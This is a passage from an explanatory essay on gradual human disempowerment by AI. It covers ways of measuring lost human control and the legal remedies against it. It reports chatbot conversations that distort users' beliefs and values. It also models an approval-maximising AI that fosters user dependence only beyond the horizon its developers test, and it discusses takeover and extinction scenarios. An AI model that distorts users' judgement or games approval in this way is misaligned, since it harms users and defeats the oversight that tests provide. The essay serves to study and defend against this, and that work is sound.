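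Even today, people also keep their capital only as long as courts and police enforce their claim to it. But a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a single confiscation could ruin someone who has only investments to live on.

These replies explain how most people could lose their influence, since most own little capital, but not how the last owners would lose theirs. That would happen only if the owners handed decisions to AI systems they could neither check nor replace, or lost the protection of the law.

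Davidson also objects that handing decisions to AI could be good for people, because well-aligned AI might be wiser and less selfish than they are. That may be true, but people would still need a way to find out if it wasn't, and to take the decisions back.

### Is adoption slow enough to correct?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to have time to make corrections. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting organisations to change how they work. Organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

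Adoption has been fast in some places since then. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, although hospitals and courts can't change nearly as quickly. Slow average adoption would not protect people if the sectors that mattered most were the fastest to adopt AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that a capable model doesn't transform an institution on the day of its release.

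The process Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require fast adoption, because it consists of many small steps. Extra time helps only if people notice the harm and can still undo those steps. In the earlier example, a profession stopped training beginners, but the number of experts didn't begin to fall for eight years. Davidson is more hopeful. He expects people to understand the problem better as it develops and to have powerful AI to help them solve it. His view is a reason to keep the means of correction working in the meantime.

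### From less influence to permanent loss

The evidence is much better for the early steps of the argument than for the later ones.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI takes over work that people did | Observed in some jobs, especially programming |
| Labour's share of income falls | Observed in the US, largely before current AI |
| Labour's share falls close to zero | Extrapolated from AI's progress |
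| Governments respond less to people they don't need | Extrapolated from oil states and the history of voting |
| Losses in the economy, state and culture reinforce one another | Argued from examples |
| Owners and leaders lose control too | Argued, and disputed |
| Nobody can ever reverse the loss | Assumed |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. People in that position might still be numerous and prosperous. Dependence on AI isn't enough to meet either condition.

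A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the second condition adds. Suppose people have lost their influence but have a 10% chance of regaining it in any decade. The chance that they are still powerless after a century is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and after three centuries it is about 4%. Their loss of influence would be terrible but almost certainly temporary. If the chance of recovery instead starts at 10% and halves every decade, they have about an 81% chance of never recovering.

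People's loss of control would be permanent only if their opportunities to recover it kept shrinking. Under past regimes, such opportunities arose because rulers died, soldiers defected and neighbouring countries did things differently. For those opportunities to disappear, AI would have to maintain its own infrastructure and enforce the rules without human help, and no powerful country could remain outside the system. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to fear each of these developments, but none has happened.

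Extinction would require still more. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until markets stopped supplying necessities. In the society of 100, restoring what the 90 people had lost took only 9% of total income. But if competition from AI made necessities four times as expensive, their 54 units would buy only what 13.5 had bought before. People would die out only if prices kept rising and no person, government or AI system with enough wealth or power was willing to pay to keep them alive.

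Andrew Critch, one of the researchers behind the "production web" story, has put the chance of extinction through this kind of gradual handover at 50%. Davidson thinks that even everyone being disempowered this way is much less likely than other AI catastrophes. Both are personal judgements. Every society so far has needed people, so there is no historical record on which to base an estimate.

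## How to detect a loss of control

An insurer that automates its claims will probably track costs, complaints and mistakes. All three can improve while its staff lose control. Suppose the AI gets 1% of the insurer's 60,000 claims a year wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of those 600 errors, so 120 reach customers. Three years later, the AI gets only 0.2% wrong, but the reviewers barely read the files and catch only 30% of its errors, so 84 reach customers. If an update then returns the AI to its old error rate, 420 errors a year will reach customers.

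Until that update, a manager would see nothing wrong. Nobody has broken a rule, because a reviewer still signs every decision. The insurer also settles claims faster and more cheaply than before. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same problem in whole economies, where rapid growth could hide a decline in people's economic influence. The people affected may not complain either. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux suggests that losing control of decisions might feel like a convenience, or even a relief.

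Performance figures measure what happens while the AI works correctly and people agree with it. To find out whether people still have effective control, someone has to check what would happen if the AI made a mistake or a person wanted a different result.

### How much one choice can change

In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control that they called "empowerment". Roughly, it is the most that an observer could learn about someone's choice by looking only at what happened afterwards. If people's choices make no difference, the outcome reveals nothing about them. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives the formal definition, which for a single choice amounts to:

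empowerment = the maximum of *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *A*)

*H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, and *H*(*O* | *A*) is the uncertainty left once we know which action the person took. The maximum is over all the ways the person could divide their choices among the available actions.

Suppose a reviewer can accept or reject an AI's recommendation. If her choice always takes effect, you can tell from the outcome which option she chose, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If the recommendation goes through whatever she does, her empowerment is zero.

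Suppose accepting always works, but rejecting takes effect only 10% of the time, perhaps because another system reinstates the other recommendations she rejected. The maximum comes when she rejects about 37% of recommendations, so that about 3.7% of all recommendations stay rejected. The uncertainty about the outcome is 0.230 bits, but 0.175 bits would remain even if we knew her choice, because we can't tell which of her rejections will take effect. Her empowerment is the difference, about 0.055 bits, or roughly a twentieth of what she had when her choice always took effect.

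If rejections take effect with probability *q*, the general result is:

log₂(1 + *q*(1 − *q*)^((1 − *q*)/*q*))

This gives a capacity of 0.32 bits when half of her rejections work and 0.76 bits when nine in ten do. So she loses nearly a quarter of her capacity even if just one rejection in ten fails.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that perfect control over *N* outcomes is worth log₂ *N* bits. A manager who can hire any of eight applicants has 3 bits of control. If an AI system shortlists two of them, she has 1 bit, although she still makes the final choice and it always takes effect.

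*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes the measure as covering both a person's control and their ability to sense it. If the reviewer never finds out what happened to the cases she rejected, her empowerment is zero even if every rejection worked.

However, empowerment measures what a person could do, whether or not they do it. A reviewer who approves everything unread still has 1 bit of empowerment, as long as a rejection would work. The measure can detect a reject button that does nothing, but not a reviewer who never thinks of pressing it. It also doesn't measure whether people understand their options. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that gives someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. That person could change almost anything but couldn't get what they wanted.

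Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to fix this by measuring power over goals. They consider each outcome a person might want and estimate the chance, *C*, that the person would achieve it if they wanted it. Leaving aside a discount for delay, they combine the chances like this:

power = log₂(*C*₁² + *C*₂² + …)

They suggest squaring the chances, which gives more weight to outcomes the person can rely on. If the reviewer can be sure of getting whichever she wants, acceptance or rejection, she still has 1 bit of power. If all her rejections take effect but she recognises only half of the recommendations she would want to reject, her power is log₂(1 + 0.5²), or 0.32 bits, while the 2005 measure still gives 1 bit.

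Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to pursue this quantity as well as measure it. Such an AI would try to increase people's long-term power, giving the most weight to those who have the least. They argue that it would accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, but their case is theoretical. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a more practical method, which trains language-model assistants to complete the obvious parts of a task and stop when the user has a real decision to make.

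An AI that helps one person can take power from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant that served one user in a small grid world while a bystander shared the space. The bystander lost power in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending heavily on the assistant's objective and abilities. A company that measured only its own staff's control could miss a loss of control among its customers.

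### Four tests for an organisation

Few organisations will calculate bits for every decision, but they can test their control by interfering slightly with their own work, most simply by planting known errors. Someone who knows the job takes past cases, alters them so that the AI's recommendation is clearly wrong, and mixes them into the reviewers' normal queue. The reviewers know that tests happen but not when, and the organisation withdraws each planted case before it can do harm. Anthropic used the same method when it inserted dangerous commands into its testers' permission requests.

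If reviewers catch 60 of 200 planted errors, their catch rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 37%. Catching 6 of 20 would also give 30%, but the interval would be about 15% to 52%, which is too wide to be very useful.

The organisation also needs to follow up the errors that reviewers catch. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* pointed out that even when someone has identified a problem, oversight can fail because the institution responds slowly or worries about liability. If the insurer would have stopped only 40 of the 60 caught errors in time, it has effective control over 20% of the planted errors, not 30%. The organisation should also count false alarms. Testers can plant only the kinds of errors they think of, so a high catch rate is less conclusive than a low one.

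An organisation can learn how many decisions people leave to the default by reversing it for a random group of cases. The insurer might take 2,000 claims that its AI recommends refusing and randomly split them into two equal groups. In the first, the refusal goes out after a day unless a reviewer stops it. In the second, the insurer pays after a day unless a reviewer confirms the refusal. If it ends up refusing 96% of the first group and 71% of the second, the default determined the result for about 25 claims in every 100 (95% confidence interval: about 22 to 28).

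A gap that large could mean that the reviewers don't care, or that they don't have time to open every file. Records of which files they opened would help to tell these apart. A gap near zero is also ambiguous, because the reviewers may be making real decisions or may be clicking "confirm" as automatically as they used to do nothing. We can use the planted errors to tell which, since reviewers who are really deciding should catch most of them.

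An organisation can test whether it still has a fallback by switching off the AI for one team on an ordinary working day. It keeps the system on standby in case someone would otherwise come to harm, and records how much work people complete, how well they do it and what they can't do at all. The insurer receives about 240 claims per working day. If its ten remaining claims staff can settle 30 a day, the backlog grows by 210 a day. If the insurer can tolerate a backlog of 2,100 claims, it would last ten working days, but rebuilding its claims team would take about nine months.

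A single planned day without AI can make an organisation look better prepared than it is, because staff can postpone awkward cases and a quarterly task probably won't fall on that day. It can also make staff look less capable than they are if they are only out of practice. A second trial a month later would show how quickly they recover. The organisation should vary who takes part, because skills that people never use unaided are less useful for returning to work without AI.

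Some obstacles to leaving an AI system appear only when an organisation tries to leave it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which depends on keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. One way to do this is to write a costed exit plan that sets out who would do the work, what data would have to move, how long each stage would take and what it would all cost, preferably with a quote from a second supplier. The organisation can then test part of the plan. One that handles claims, for example, could export 500 of them and ask the second supplier to process them. The test could reveal, before an emergency, that the export leaves out notes the AI relied on.

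The organisation needs to compare the plan's cost with what it could afford, and the time the plan would take with how long it could manage in the meantime. If the insurer could raise £1 million, it could pay the £750,000 to change supplier but not the £1.85 million to give up AI. If the cost of changing supplier rises to £1.1 million in next year's plan, lock-in is getting worse, even if everyone is happy with the current supplier.

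### Indicators for a whole society

A society can't switch off its AI for a day to test whether people are still in control. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking indicators of human influence in the economy, culture and politics, though they admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital. This is difficult because the result depends on how statisticians value AI's contribution. If a solicitor charges £1,000 for a contract that an AI drafted for £2, saving nine of the usual ten hours of work, AI's share is 0.2% based on what the solicitor paid for it and 90% based on the hours it replaced. They also suggest counting major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, but a company could report such a decision as human because an executive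 signed it. Their proposal to track unsupervised AI spending looks more practical, since payment companies could count the money that AI agents spend without anyone's approval.

The cultural indicators include the share of popular content that people create and how many people have close relationships with AI. The political ones include the complexity of legislation, the use of AI in courts and security services, and how effectively democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Complexity is a weak sign of AI's influence, because tax law was hard to understand long before computers. The effectiveness of democracy is a much more direct sign of whether people still have control. Researchers could check whether policy still changes when public opinion does, though the dispute over Gilens and Page's figures shows how hard that is.

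Moon and Boudreaux offer a more exact method for groups that make decisions together. They identify "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement settles the matter whatever everyone else wants, and track how large the smallest ones are and who belongs to them. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members are decisive, so there are ten possible coalitions of three. If AI agents replace two members, only one of the ten is entirely human. If AI agents replace three members, none of the ten is entirely human, and the three agents can decide everything without the two remaining people.

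These counts would miss an AI that has no vote but decides which options reach the committee, a problem that Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. All five members could be human and still choose between two proposals that an AI had picked from eight. RAND therefore also suggests watching how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks a system has authority over. It is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making. These figures also need interpreting. People may override an AI less often because they have stopped thinking or because it has stopped making mistakes.

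*Memetic Capture* proposes a single score for culture, the Cultural Human Influence Index. It is a weighted average of four measures: how much popular culture people produce, how much of its distribution they control, how much they interact with one another rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-made or AI-selected culture is compared with human culture. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7 has an index of 0.6. If people then lost all control over distribution but interacted with one another more, the scores might be 0.8, 0, 0.9 and 0.7, and the index would still be 0.6. Each country would set its own weights, so a government could choose ones that raised its score.

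A single number also can't show how influence is distributed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, and acknowledges that the scale leaves open how agency is distributed among people. A country where everyone scores 0.5 has the same average as one where half the people score 1 and the other half score 0.

*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, is meant to gather indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society in one place. That would make trends easier to follow, but it wouldn't solve the main problem with such indicators. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, they mostly measure how much people use AI and don't separate uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. For example, if AI writes all of a company's code, the programmers may have lost control, or they may be building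 things they couldn't have built before.

### What 1.5 million conversations showed

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, is the largest attempt so far to measure loss of control in ordinary use. The researchers analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways a conversation could disempower the user: by giving them false beliefs ("reality distortion"), by replacing their moral judgements with the AI's ("value judgement distortion"), or by leading them to hand over personal decisions and act against their own values ("action distortion").

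One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as severe reality distortion, while failing to correct a mistaken statistic was mild. These are the approximate rates that Anthropic published:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
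| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. In software development, which made up about 40% of conversations, the figure was below 1%. The researchers also looked for circumstances that might make users easier to influence. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis, and about one in 2,500 showed severe dependence on the AI.

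Most users willingly asked Claude what to do or say, and they usually accepted the answer. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

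The researchers studied ratings and trends in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. A company that relied on user ratings to find these cases would therefore miss many of them, and one that trained its models to maximise ratings might produce more of them.

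Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025, though they remained below 10% of the rated sample. A shift toward personal topics explains at most part of the rise, because rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic reports that its models have become less sycophantic with each generation, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to more flattering models alone.

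The severe rates are less certain than they look. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so many ratings could still be wrong. If the model mislabelled just one in ten moderate cases of reality distortion as severe, those mistakes would make up over half of the severe total. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, mostly without knowing what the user valued or did next. And the data come from one company's users, who may behave differently from people who choose other chatbots.

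The study's definition of disempowerment is also narrower than loss of effective control. It excludes lost skills unless people need them to perceive the world accurately or live by their values, so someone who relies on satellite navigation and can't steer by the stars doesn't count. The study wouldn't detect lock-in either. The electrician who can no longer price a job or afford to leave her agent might have thousands of exchanges with it, and the study's first filter would probably discard them all.

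### Missing baselines, gamed targets and late warnings

If reviewers catch 30% of errors, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing the rate before the AI arrived. It may have been 80%, or the reviewers may always have been careless. An organisation can make the comparison if it tests its staff before adopting a system or keeps some offices without it for a while. A country where nearly everyone already uses AI has no comparison group left.

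Even a good baseline can change as people lose skills. Suppose the electrician's own quotes used to be 3% too low on average, her agent's are 8% too low, and hers would now be 12% too low because she is out of practice. The agent's quotes are four percentage points better than what she can do today, but five points worse than what she could do when she hired it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) therefore measures loss against what a person could have secured at the start without the AI, and rejects empowerment as a measure of loss partly because it doesn't provide this comparison.

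People change their behaviour to suit a measure once it becomes a target. If a regulator required reviewers to overrule 5% of decisions, three reviewers handling 2,000 a day could meet the target by overruling 100 trivial ones. Planting errors to test reviewers stops working if they learn to recognise the test cases, which they will if every case has a round number or comes on the first Monday of the month. An organisation gets more reliable results if it varies the cases and doesn't tie bonuses to how reviewers do on them.

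Some indicators change too late to help. If a profession stopped training beginners, a count of new trainees would show the problem immediately, years before a count of experts would. The early signs are usually duller, such as how many people still practise a task or how long it would take to carry out a plan to stop using an AI system.

A test at launch, however, can come too early. Oberman models someone who takes advice from an AI that can only talk, such as a driver who asks for directions. Each use increases the driver's reliance by a fraction of their remaining independence. If that fraction is 1% and reliance never fades, the AI steers 1% of the driver's choices after one use, 63% after 100 and 97% after a year of daily use, although no single use adds more than one percentage point.

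The AI's incentives can also change over time. In another of Oberman's examples, a developer rewards an AI for winning its user's approval. A message that encourages dependence lowers approval by 0.1 points immediately but raises it by up to 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. Over 15 rounds, the later gains would total at most 0.097, so an AI that maximised its reward would never send such a message. Over 16 rounds, they could total 0.102, so the AI would send one. A developer who tested the AI only in conversations of 15 rounds or fewer would see no sign of the problem.

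AI suppliers hold much of the evidence. Anthropic could study 1.5 million conversations because it had them, and it used its own models to judge its own product. The researchers published their rating instructions so that others could repeat the work, but outsiders still need another company's conversations to apply them to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) adds that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so their own staff may struggle to check whether the oversight works. A customer can rely less on the supplier's figures by keeping logs of what the AI recommended, what people decided and what happened next.

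### Satisfied or resigned?

People who have handed over a decision and don't want it back are the hardest to classify. One may have compared the options and decided that the AI does the job better, while another may have stopped imagining that things could be different. Both will probably give the same answers in a satisfaction survey.

One way to tell satisfied users from resigned ones is to make leaving easy. A company could take 1,000 users who seem content and offer a random half of them a month with a good alternative, including help with moving their data and relearning the work. Afterwards, all 1,000 could stay or leave without expense or extra work. If 5% of those offered the trial leave, compared with 3% of the others, most of the users were probably satisfied. If 35% of those offered the trial leave, many had been putting up with the AI or didn't know what they were missing, like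 the people who kept using Bing after being paid to try it. A month may be too short to restore a skill that took years to build, so even this test could mistake some resigned people for satisfied ones.

Interviews can help explain the numbers, but researchers have to be willing to believe what people tell them. Boudreaux sometimes treats convenience as a warning sign. That is sensible for someone deciding how to use a chatbot, but it is a poor rule for research because good tools are convenient too. If researchers count complaints as evidence of lost control and contentment as evidence that people haven't noticed the loss, no result could show that people are still in control. People who go back to the AI after a fair trial of the alternative have probably made a choice, even if the researcher would have chosen differently.

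## How people can contest these arrangements

Someone who decides an AI system doesn't suit them may still find it hard to object, because nobody has forbidden anything. Suppose the insurer has 60,000 claimants a year and its AI underpays each by £40, or £2.4 million in total. If complaining takes three hours and a claimant values their time at £15 an hour, they would give up £45 worth of time to recover £40. Each claimant is better off accepting the payment, so the insurer gets no complaints.

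A claimant who wanted to complain would struggle to find the decision that caused the problem. A director chose the system, its supplier set the defaults, and a reviewer approved the payment. Hopkins and colleagues describe this as a "many hands" problem, in which everyone can pass the blame to someone else. AI makes it worse because one firm's product often runs on a second firm's model and a third firm's servers, with little documentation of who depends on whom.

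People who refuse to use a system usually bear the consequences alone. If one of 300 job applicants declines to be interviewed by an AI, the employer still has 299 others. If all 300 declined, the employer would have to find a human interviewer, but no applicant can count on the others to decline.

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating people for it and preventing it. A claimant who wins back £40 is compensated, but the AI continues to underpay everyone else. A remedy better protects effective control if it makes refusing easier, people can use it without expert help, and it still works when competitors elsewhere don't have to follow it.

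### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans organisations from leaving decisions with legal or similarly significant effects entirely to machines. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* lists three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, a contract requires the decision, or a law authorises it. Organisations that use an exception must have safeguards, such as letting people ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the result.

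The ban applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* This helps people who don't know that a machine made the decision.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the ban by having a person sign off on the decision. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored people but didn't lend to them. A bank employee made the final decision to refuse credit but relied heavily on SCHUFA's score. The court ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts automatically, with little more than symbolic human involvement.

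Much delegation still falls outside Article 22's ban. The ban doesn't cover software that merely supports a decision, or cases in which a person can change the software's result and really does review it, according to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*. If an employer's AI ranks 300 applicants and a manager reads only the top ten applications, the manager chooses whom to hire, but the software may have in effect rejected the other 290. Those applicants would have to show how much the manager relied on the ranking, and the employer holds most of the evidence.

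A second ruling makes that evidence easier to get. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU held in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer was entitled to an explanation of which personal data the assessment had used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result could help. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see.

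The ruling applies far beyond this phone contract, but few people would go to court twice over €10 a month, as this customer did. In a 2019 EU survey, 41% of people had heard of their right to have a say in automated decisions, and about 8% said they had used it.

Governments can also weaken the right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies automate decisions needed for a contract even where a person could make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to this move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise between member states later dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Britain kept the ban when it left the EU but relaxed it in a 2025 law. Organisations there can now automate most significant decisions that don't use sensitive data, as long as people can ask for a human to review them.

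### Services and payments without digital tools

Some laws preserve ways of doing things that don't depend on software. In 2022, France's highest administrative court ruled that the state could require foreigners to apply online for certain residence permits only if it helped those who struggled and offered another route to those who still couldn't apply online. In 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to a life offline. In October 2024, Norway strengthened customers' right to pay cash in shops.

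People need no expertise to visit an office or hand over a banknote. But these alternatives cost more per person as fewer people use them. Norwegians use cash for only about 2% or 3% of payments in shops, but the shops still need change and somewhere to deposit their takings. These laws also protect access to a service but don't control how it makes decisions, so an official at a counter can type an application into the same AI system that the website uses.

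### Choice screens and the Google remedies

A choice screen asks people to pick a browser or search engine instead of giving them a default. The EU's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to show such screens since March 2024. Brave, a small browser company, said its daily iPhone installations in the EU rose from about 7,500 to 11,000 after Apple introduced the screen. But Google still handles around 90% of European searches.

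The result was different in Russia, where Google offered Android users a choice of search engines after a 2017 settlement. The share of Android searches going to the Russian company Yandex rose from under 40% to about half by the end of 2018. Millions of Russians already knew Yandex from their computers. By contrast, only 1.2% of Google users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment moved to Bing when asked to choose. Choice screens seem to work best when people already know an alternative they like, and users of AI assistants may not.

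In September 2025, the American court that ruled against Google banned exclusive distribution contracts for the company's search engine, browser and AI assistants, including Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. The judge refused to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying for default positions, but he later limited default contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026.

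These remedies had made no obvious difference to search by the end of 2025, when Google still had about 90% of the world market. They may matter more for AI, where habits are newer. Google can't require a phone maker to install Gemini in return for access to its app store, so phone makers are freer to offer a rival assistant, though users would still get whichever one the phone maker preferred.

### Taking data elsewhere

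Portability rules counter lock-in by making it easier to leave a service. Since 2018, the GDPR has let people take personal data they provided to one service and move it to another. About 13% of people in a 2019 survey said they had used this right. The right generally doesn't cover conclusions a company draws from the data, such as an AI assistant's notes on what someone prefers.

The Digital Markets Act adds stronger duties for the largest platforms. It also requires some of them to make their products work with competitors' products. In November 2025 WhatsApp began letting Europeans exchange messages with users of two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket. Burnat and Davidson point out that these rules weren't designed for AI suppliers. Ordinary competition law can sometimes fill the gap. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival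 AI chatbots off WhatsApp.

The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives cloud customers new rights. They can leave on two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge customers for switching. Switching could be much more common, since the UK's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of British cloud customers changed provider each year.

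But exit fees are often a small part of the cost of switching. If the insurer's £750,000 cost of changing AI supplier included £20,000 in exit fees, abolishing them would cut the total by less than 3%. Burnat and Davidson expect portability to help most where a customer has a lot to lose from an AI's mistakes and can monitor it well. A hospital with its own technical staff might therefore benefit, while the electrician would probably need to hire someone.

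Even an easy procedure doesn't make switching common. Since 2013, a free service has moved British bank customers' money and regular payments to a new account within seven working days. Customers use it about a million times a year, though Britain has tens of millions of accounts. Many customers who don't switch may like their bank.

### Union agreements

Collective agreements can remove the penalty workers face when they refuse AI alone. After a 148-day strike in 2023, American film and television writers won a contract under which a studio can't require a writer to use AI software. The studio must also tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees. Refusing doesn't lose a writer work to a more compliant colleague, because the studio can't require the colleague to use AI either.

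American dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts went further with a six-year contract, agreed in 2025, that bans fully automated terminals. The ban protects jobs more clearly than control, since workers can keep their jobs and still have little say over what an AI decides. It may also raise shipping costs for customers, who had no vote on the contract.

A union or works council can supply expertise that individual workers lack. Since 2021, German works councils, which represent a firm's employees, have been entitled to bring in an expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess AI. But only about a tenth of American employees belong to a union, and freelance illustrators and self-employed electricians have no employer to bargain with.

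### Public purchasing and liability

Governments can contest lock-in as customers. Public bodies in the EU spend about 14% of its economic output on goods, services and building work, and many suppliers will accept their terms to get that business. In April 2025 the White House told federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, partly by making sure they can move their data and models. An agency could also ask for the right to plant known errors, or for a trial export to another supplier before it signs. Burnat and Davidson's model suggests that such tests are worth specifying, because suppliers tend to meet only the requirements a buyer can see.

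Purchasing terms protect human control only if the buyer wants them to, and a powerful buyer can also ask for less of it. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, and the government moved to stop using its products.

Liability changes a supplier's incentives even if the customer stays. Suppose a regulator in Burnat and Davidson's example added a penalty tied directly to the harm, a fifth as large as the one that depends on evidence from monitoring. By their equations, the chance of harm would fall from 37% to 19%, even if leaving stayed very hard. Making it much easier to leave, without the added penalty, would lower the chance only to 27%.

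Existing law is less direct. In October 2025, the EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to get evidence and prove fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. They must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive covers people's injuries and some damage to their property and data, but not a business's lost profits, so the electrician couldn't use it to recover her losses on underpriced quotes.

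### Action against AI developers

Some campaigners want courts to stop AI developers before people come to depend on the next models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco on 12 November. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, and warn that increasingly autonomous AI could lead to a permanent loss of control.

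The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, arguing that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems. They say the threat has forced them to divert their own resources from other work, which is an unusual way to sue over scattered harm without finding thousands of people with small losses. Even if they won, people would find it no easier to leave the AI systems they already use.

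Three bills in the US Congress would each create a regulator with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on human control, because it would let a federal agency require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The agency could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. But the act was still a discussion draft on 4 December 2026, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

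Britain wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The first of its four proposed principles is that people should be able to tell when AI "is going wrong and step in", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This covers noticing a problem and having the power to intervene, but not whether people could bear the consequences of intervening. The compact is still only a proposal, and people couldn't use its principles in court unless national laws backed them.

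### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What it acts on | Does it make refusing cheaper? | Can people use it without expertise? | Does it survive outside competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to a human decision | Review that no longer decides | Yes, if the review is real | To ask, yes; to prove a sham review, rarely | Yes, for firms serving people in the EU |
| Offline services and cash | Defaults and infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes, but costs per user rise |
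| Choice screens | Defaults | Slightly | Yes | Yes, on devices sold there |
| Portability and cloud switching | Lock-in | Partly | Individuals sometimes, firms rarely | Yes, for suppliers selling there |
| Union agreements | Pressure from employers | Yes, for workers they cover | Yes, the union negotiates | Only if the work can't easily move |
| Public purchasing terms | Lock-in | Yes, for the buyer | No | Yes, if the buyer is large |
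| Liability | Suppliers' incentives | No | Rarely | Yes, for products sold there |
| Limits on AI developers | Competition between developers | No | Yes, regulators act | Weakly, without an international agreement |

The answers in the last column depend mostly on where a rule applies. If the EU requires human review for European customers, a foreign insurer that sells there has to provide it too. But if a country lets its programmers refuse AI tools, their employers may have to compete with firms abroad whose programmers can't refuse. Rules about how firms treat customers are therefore easier to keep than rules about how they produce things. Port work is an exception because it can't easily move abroad. An importer in New York can't easily have its ships unloaded in Rotterdam instead.

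### The case against intervening

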